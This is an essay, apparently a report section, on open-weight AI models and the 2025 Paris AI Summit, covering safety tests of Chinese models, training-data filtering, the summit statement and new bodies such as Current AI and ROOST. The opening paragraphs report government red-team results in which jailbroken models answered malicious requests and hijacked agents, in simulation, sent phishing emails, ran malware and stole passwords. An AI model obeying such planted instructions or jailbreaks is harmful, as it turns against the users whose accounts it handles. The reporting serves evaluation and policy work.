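In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models, including R1, with four American models, and DeepSeek's did worse. When CAISI used a common technique for getting round refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model, an updated R1, complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also tested the models as agents, which carry out tasks such as handling email on a user's behalf, by planting instructions meant to divert them. The agent based on the updated R1 was on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow these instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

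CAISI had a stake in the results. President Trump's AI Action Plan had required it to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The gap is too wide to dismiss for that reason, but it doesn't show that openness caused it, because one of the four American models was gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI had published.

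Chinese open-weight models have since improved in some respects. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used publicly known tricks, and none of the public hijacking attacks succeeded against it. But it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. It also never refused to build an attack when the request had no obviously malicious purpose. British and American government testers found a similar weakness in Kimi K3, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

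These tests are most useful to a company deciding whether to trust a model with its email. They are less useful for judging what determined criminals could do, because CAISI tested what people could achieve by typing requests, and someone who has the weights can go further. When the attacker is an expert, a model's abilities matter more than its refusals. CAISI itself calls its results for GLM-5.2 a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

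The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition of Bengio's report, estimates that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of open models in ability. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found a shorter lag on narrow hacking tasks, where GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. The institute treats the lag as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the strongest closed models can use them to find and fix flaws before attackers have similar models without safeguards, although four months is a short time for a hospital to fix its computers.

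### Leaving the knowledge out

If users can strip out a model's safeguards, its developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering the training data, for example by removing texts about how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Users then can't unlock that knowledge by removing safeguards, although someone who already has the missing material could supply it to the model.

The 2026 safety report cites research in which filtering training data was ten times as effective at preventing harmful retraining as defences added later. But filtering may also make a model worse at legitimate work, such as medical research. OpenAI used some of these newer defences in gpt-oss. It then retrained the model for harmful uses and reported that this version did not reach the company's threshold for high capability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*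 (2026) lists filtering and this kind of worst-case test among the priorities for open-weight models. François and colleagues had left most work on training data out of their agenda, except for removing child abuse images, so they said little about what now looks like one of the better answers to the misuse argument.

Filtering seems less effective against hacking. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training of the model, which it released in October 2026. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still far above its predecessor's 33 per cent. On those figures, filtering reversed about a sixth of the 57.5-point rise.

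A likely reason is that hacking uses much the same skills as writing and repairing software, which developers want their models to have. Knowing how to make a particular pathogen is easier to separate from the rest of biology. Moonshot still deserves some credit for accepting a lower score in a competitive market. But the weights became public on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), so anyone can now download a model far better at hacking than its predecessor.

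### Has anyone been hurt?

The strongest evidence of actual harm is still the increase in sexual imagery described in the 2025 safety report. Several studies linked that increase to the open release of image generators, so it also meets the marginal-risk test. But most people in Paris were arguing about language models, which are a different technology, and the finding doesn't show that releasing R1 or Llama did comparable damage.

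The public evidence is much weaker for language models. The 2026 safety report's chapter on open-weight models explains how criminals could misuse them but describes no particular attack. The government tests of DeepSeek, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 measured the models' abilities in simulated environments, not actual crimes. Some alarming examples have proved dubious. François and colleagues note that FraudGPT and WormGPT, chatbots advertised to criminals, reportedly lacked the abilities claimed for them and were closer to scams.

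A low number of known cases could mean that misuse is rare or that it goes undetected. OpenAI can search its records for customers who ask ChatGPT to help with fraud and publish what it finds. Nobody keeps comparable records for a copy of DeepSeek on a private computer, and investigators may never learn which model a criminal used. Counts of known cases will therefore tend to understate the misuse of open models relative to closed ones.

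## What did the advocacy change, and how did safety advocates react?

Governments in Paris did not address who may publish a powerful model's weights or what tests should come first. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which the French presidency released on 11 February, has one phrase about open models. The signatories list "solutions - focusing on open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks", together with science and policy standards, as principles behind their actions.

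### What the phrase commits anyone to

Advocates got recognition from this phrase, but not much else. It describes the work of the summit and makes no promises about the future. Nobody defined "open", so Llama could count despite the conditions Meta attaches to it, and R1 could count even though its training data wasn't released. "Countries frameworks" presumably means each country's own laws and policies. A government that funds open models and one that forbids the release of the most capable ones could both sign in good faith. The text doesn't require developers to test a model before publishing its weights, or governments to allow publication. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) calls the statement a "non-binding instrument".

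Some of the advocates' other themes appear later in the statement. The signatories want to avoid "market concentration", and they announce a platform for public interest AI that will support openness, data and model development. A footnote limits the whole statement to civil uses, so it does not cover military use of open-weight models.

In a short paragraph on safety, the signatories praise the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits, note the voluntary commitments made there, and promise to keep working on transparency and on the risks AI poses to "information integrity". They don't mention cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of human control.

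*Leaked*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, points out that the earlier summits had gone further. At Bletchley Park, governments including France's warned of substantial risks from deliberate misuse and from AI that escapes human control. In Seoul, they agreed to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless mitigated, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The Paris statement contains no thresholds or timetable for setting them.

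This omission matters a good deal for open models because nobody can recall published weights. A developer would have had to check a model against the threshold before releasing it, so a threshold would have worked as a release test for open weights even if its text never used the word "open".

### Older than the speeches

The phrase about open models was already in the draft of 30 January that Transformer published, so nothing said at the Grand Palais produced it. It was also in the version that EU governments received on 7 February, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). After that, the drafters filled in some blanks, such as the number of countries, and rewrote one sentence about AI governance.

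It is harder to say whether R1 had anything to do with it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August 2024 | The Future of Life Institute already refers to the meeting as the "AI Action Summit" |
| November 2024 | The institute sorts its advice for the summit under science, solutions and standards |
| 14 January 2025 | The European Commission shows EU governments a draft statement |
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1; President Trump takes office |
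| 21 January | The Commission presents a draft again |
| 30 January | Date on the leaked draft, which includes the open-models phrase |
| 31 January | The Commission presents a draft for the third time |
| 4 February | The Commission submits the final version for EU approval |
| 10–11 February | The summit takes place |

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, used the three headings in *FLI Interim Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (Bello, 2024). The structure of the sentence is therefore at least two months older than R1. The Council of the European Union gives the dates of the January drafts but not their wording, so the words "focusing on open AI models" could have been added before or after DeepSeek released R1. French officials hardly needed R1 to give them the idea, since their AI commission had favoured open models in 2024, but R1 may have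 made other governments readier to accept it.

### Who signed and who didn't

The AI Action Summit's list of signatories has 57 states, although its numbering goes up to 58 because Estonia appears twice. China, India and every EU member signed. So did 15 organisations, including the UN, the OECD and the European Commission. Hugging Face was the only company among them. Mistral and Meta, which had argued for open models in Paris, are not on the list.

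The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign in Paris. Wildeford adds in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines had signed at Bletchley Park but did not sign in Paris.

Neither Washington nor London gave a reason that concerned open models. In its report on the American refusal, VOV World quotes Vice President JD Vance as wanting international rules that would foster AI technology and not strangle it. He also spoke of a "spirit of openness and collaboration", referring to relations between countries. The British government cited national security and "global governance", according to eWeek's *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit*, and a minister denied that Britain was siding with the Americans. The national security concerns could well include open weights, but no British official is on record as saying so, and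 counting Britain as an opponent of open models on this evidence would be a guess.

### Current AI and its $400 million

The advocates had more success with funding. On 11 February a new organisation called Current AI launched with $400 million from the French government, philanthropies and companies including Google and Salesforce. The MacArthur Foundation, one of the funders, puts Current AI's target at $2.5 billion over five years. Current AI appears to be the unnamed platform announced in the Paris statement. Eight of the nine founding countries listed in the statement are also Current AI country partners. India is the exception, and Switzerland is Current AI's ninth country partner.

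Several people who argued for open models backed Current AI. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) lists its "champions", including Arthur Mensch of Mistral, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and the head of Kyutai, the French laboratory that Bouverot had praised.

But Current AI's plans are mostly about data rather than publishing weights. Its founder, Martin Tisné, who was also France's envoy for public interest AI, told Kahn (2025), in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*, that the main obstacle to public-interest AI was a lack of data, not computing power. Much of the data that could help with cancer research, for instance, is not on the internet, and governments often hold it in forms that outsiders can't easily use. Tisné wanted to open up such data securely, pay for small models with specific uses,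 and support a "resilient open source AI ecosystem". Current AI was offering to pay for data, which the best-known open-weight developers had held back when they released R1 and Llama.

Current AI has been slow to award grants. The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*, which draws on a TechCrunch interview with chief executive Ayah Bdeir, reports that it made its first grants in June 2026, sixteen months after its launch. It gave $3.2 million to four organisations working in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. That is 0.8 per cent of the $400 million, and less than the $5.6 million DeepSeek reportedly spent on the final training of V3.

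Besides making grants, Current AI worked with the Indian government's language unit on Suno Sutra, a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. In July 2026 it launched Alpha Chat, an open-source chatbot that ten organisations assembled in seven weeks. Bdeir rejects the idea that $3.2 million is too little, saying "Scale is not always the measure." Her argument is reasonable for data sets in small languages, where a modest grant can pay for recordings that no company would bother to make, but it is weaker for anyone who hoped that Current AI would reduce Europe's dependence on American models.

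The grants also expose a disagreement about openness. One project builds tools that keep Indigenous people's data inside their territory in the Amazon. Bdeir complains that companies have trained models on missionaries' Bible translations before the speakers of those languages had consented. A community that wants to decide who uses its recordings can't also let everyone use them for any purpose. The strict definition of open-source AI requires that freedom for the finished system. Bdeir admits that none of the grantees has fully worked out who should own the data.

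### ROOST and the open-source filter

Another organisation, Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST), launched at the summit on 10 February. It is a non-profit that grew out of Columbia University and gives away online safety software. Its first priority was tools to "detect, review, and report" child sexual abuse material, according to an AFP story in the Daily Tribune (2025), which puts its funding at $27 million for four years. Camille François's *Launching ROOST* gives the sum as $28 million and lists Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox among the founders. François had also co-written the Mozilla and Columbia proceedings that called for shared safety tools, so ROOST put part of that agenda into practice within months.

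Its case for openness resembles the argument for national independence on a smaller scale. The chat service Discord relied on Smyte, a commercial moderation system, but lost access after Twitter bought it. According to François, the experience convinced Discord that an open system would be better. Cost is another reason, since the social network Bluesky says that matching the established platforms' protections takes hundreds of tools and millions of dollars.

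The operator of a small forum can install ROOST's filter to check what users upload, and a criminal gains little from a copy, except perhaps clues about how to avoid detection. The weights of a strong general-purpose language model, by contrast, give everyone who downloads them the model's abilities, including any skill at hacking. So governments could fully support open-source filters and still oppose the release of some models.

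ROOST has since begun to work more directly on AI models. In June 2026 it announced a partnership with Mila, the Montreal research institute that Yoshua Bengio founded. On 9 July Mila released an early version of their first result, an open-source model that checks chatbot conversations in real time and is meant to stop chatbots from encouraging young people to kill themselves (Mila, 2026). Bengio was the best-known critic of open weights in Paris, but the release does not contradict his criticism, because he was worried about handing dangerous abilities to criminals.

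OpenUK saw such tools as the right approach to safety in general. It approved of what it called a turn from "safety to solutions", and its report described Bengio's safety report as "somewhat out of kilter" with a more pragmatic summit that "looked to tools not rules". Amanda Brock, OpenUK's chief executive, contrasted ROOST's tools with the EU's "cumbersome and complex AI Act", according to Tech.eu's *New ROOST initiative launches at Paris AI Summit* (2025).

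Free safety tools help companies that want to be careful but can't afford to build their own. They have no effect on companies that don't bother to install them, and such companies are usually the reason governments make rules. Free tools also complement rules, since it is easier to require chatbot developers to use a suicide filter once a free one exists.

### What the safety advocates objected to

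Safety advocates were mostly angry about the summit, but not about openness. In a statement Anthropic published, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity" and said the next one should focus on keeping democracies ahead in AI, on security risks, and on the economic upheaval that powerful AI could bring. He asked governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help outside evaluators measure dangerous abilities. He did not mention open models, but some of his proposals would affect them, because tighter control of advanced chips would make it harder for DeepSeek to train its next open model. That would benefit Anthropic, which sells closed models.

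Bengio reached a similar verdict. In a post on X quoted in Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025), he wrote that AI poses major risks that leaders needed to take much more seriously, and that the summit "missed this opportunity." He did not blame open models for the summit's failure.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the declaration's silence on catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, called the summit a "belly-flop" and said it almost felt like an attempt to undo Bletchley. His institute had urged countries not to sign the declaration because it was vague and unambitious, CSIS reports. None of these complaints depends on whether a model's weights are public,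 so deleting the declaration's phrase about open models would not have addressed them.

Others saw some good in the summit. Nick Moës, who runs the AI governance think tank The Future Society, told Transformer that the public interest platform was "promising", though he wanted stronger international action on risk. Rebecca Finlay, head of the Partnership on AI, thought the right people were having the right conversations, and her organisation signed the statement. In *The Paris AI Summit*, the Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green also called the summit a missed opportunity, but welcomed its move away from talk of existential threats.

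### Did openness push safety aside?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described Paris as "centrally coordination against AI Safety" (Zvi, in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*). The timing doesn't support blaming the advocates of open models very well, even though the statement included their favourite phrase and left out thresholds for dangerous models.

The French had decided on a different kind of summit long before R1 appeared. *Paris AI Safety Breakfast #1* (Bello, 2024) already used the name "AI Action Summit" in August 2024, six months before the meeting, and CSIS sees the change of name as a sign of the change in purpose. Bouverot, who ran the preparations, dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them, according to Transformer. With that opinion, she had little reason to put thresholds on the agenda, whatever she thought of open models.

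Economic interests also contributed to the change. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) attributes it to competition and economic growth. Euronews (2025) described France as "open for business" and compared the summit to a tech fair. Governments hoping to attract data centres did not want to frighten investors, and would have had the same concern even if every model had been closed. Most of the money Macron and von der Leyen announced was for computing power, which both closed and open developers need.

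The new American government made an agreement on safety even less likely. Vance told the summit, "I am not here to talk about AI safety." RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* cites a report in The Times that the Americans had insisted on a text without existential risk, the environment or the United Nations. If the report is right, the organisers ignored two of the three demands, since the final statement refers repeatedly to the environment and the UN. It leaves out existential risk, but the organisers may not have needed persuading, because that was already missing from the draft of 30 January, ten days after Trump took office.

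Hersey (2025), in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show*, reported on 4 February that the drafters had also further lowered their ambitions in other parts of the text, on human rights, jobs, the environment and global governance. These changes look more like a general effort to avoid offending anyone than a campaign for open models.

Openness played a supporting part. Anyone who shared the French AI commission's suspicion that alarm about advanced AI suited big American companies could treat support for open models as a reason to discount the warnings. ROOST also gave the organisers a real safety achievement to cite, and François thanked Macron for making it "a key outcome" of the summit. But child protection software was not a substitute for the thresholds that governments had promised in Seoul.

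Russell was still pressing governments a year later, at the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Fortune (2026) quotes him as calling it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". He was talking about the race between technology companies to build the best model, and the leaders in that race mostly do not release their weights.
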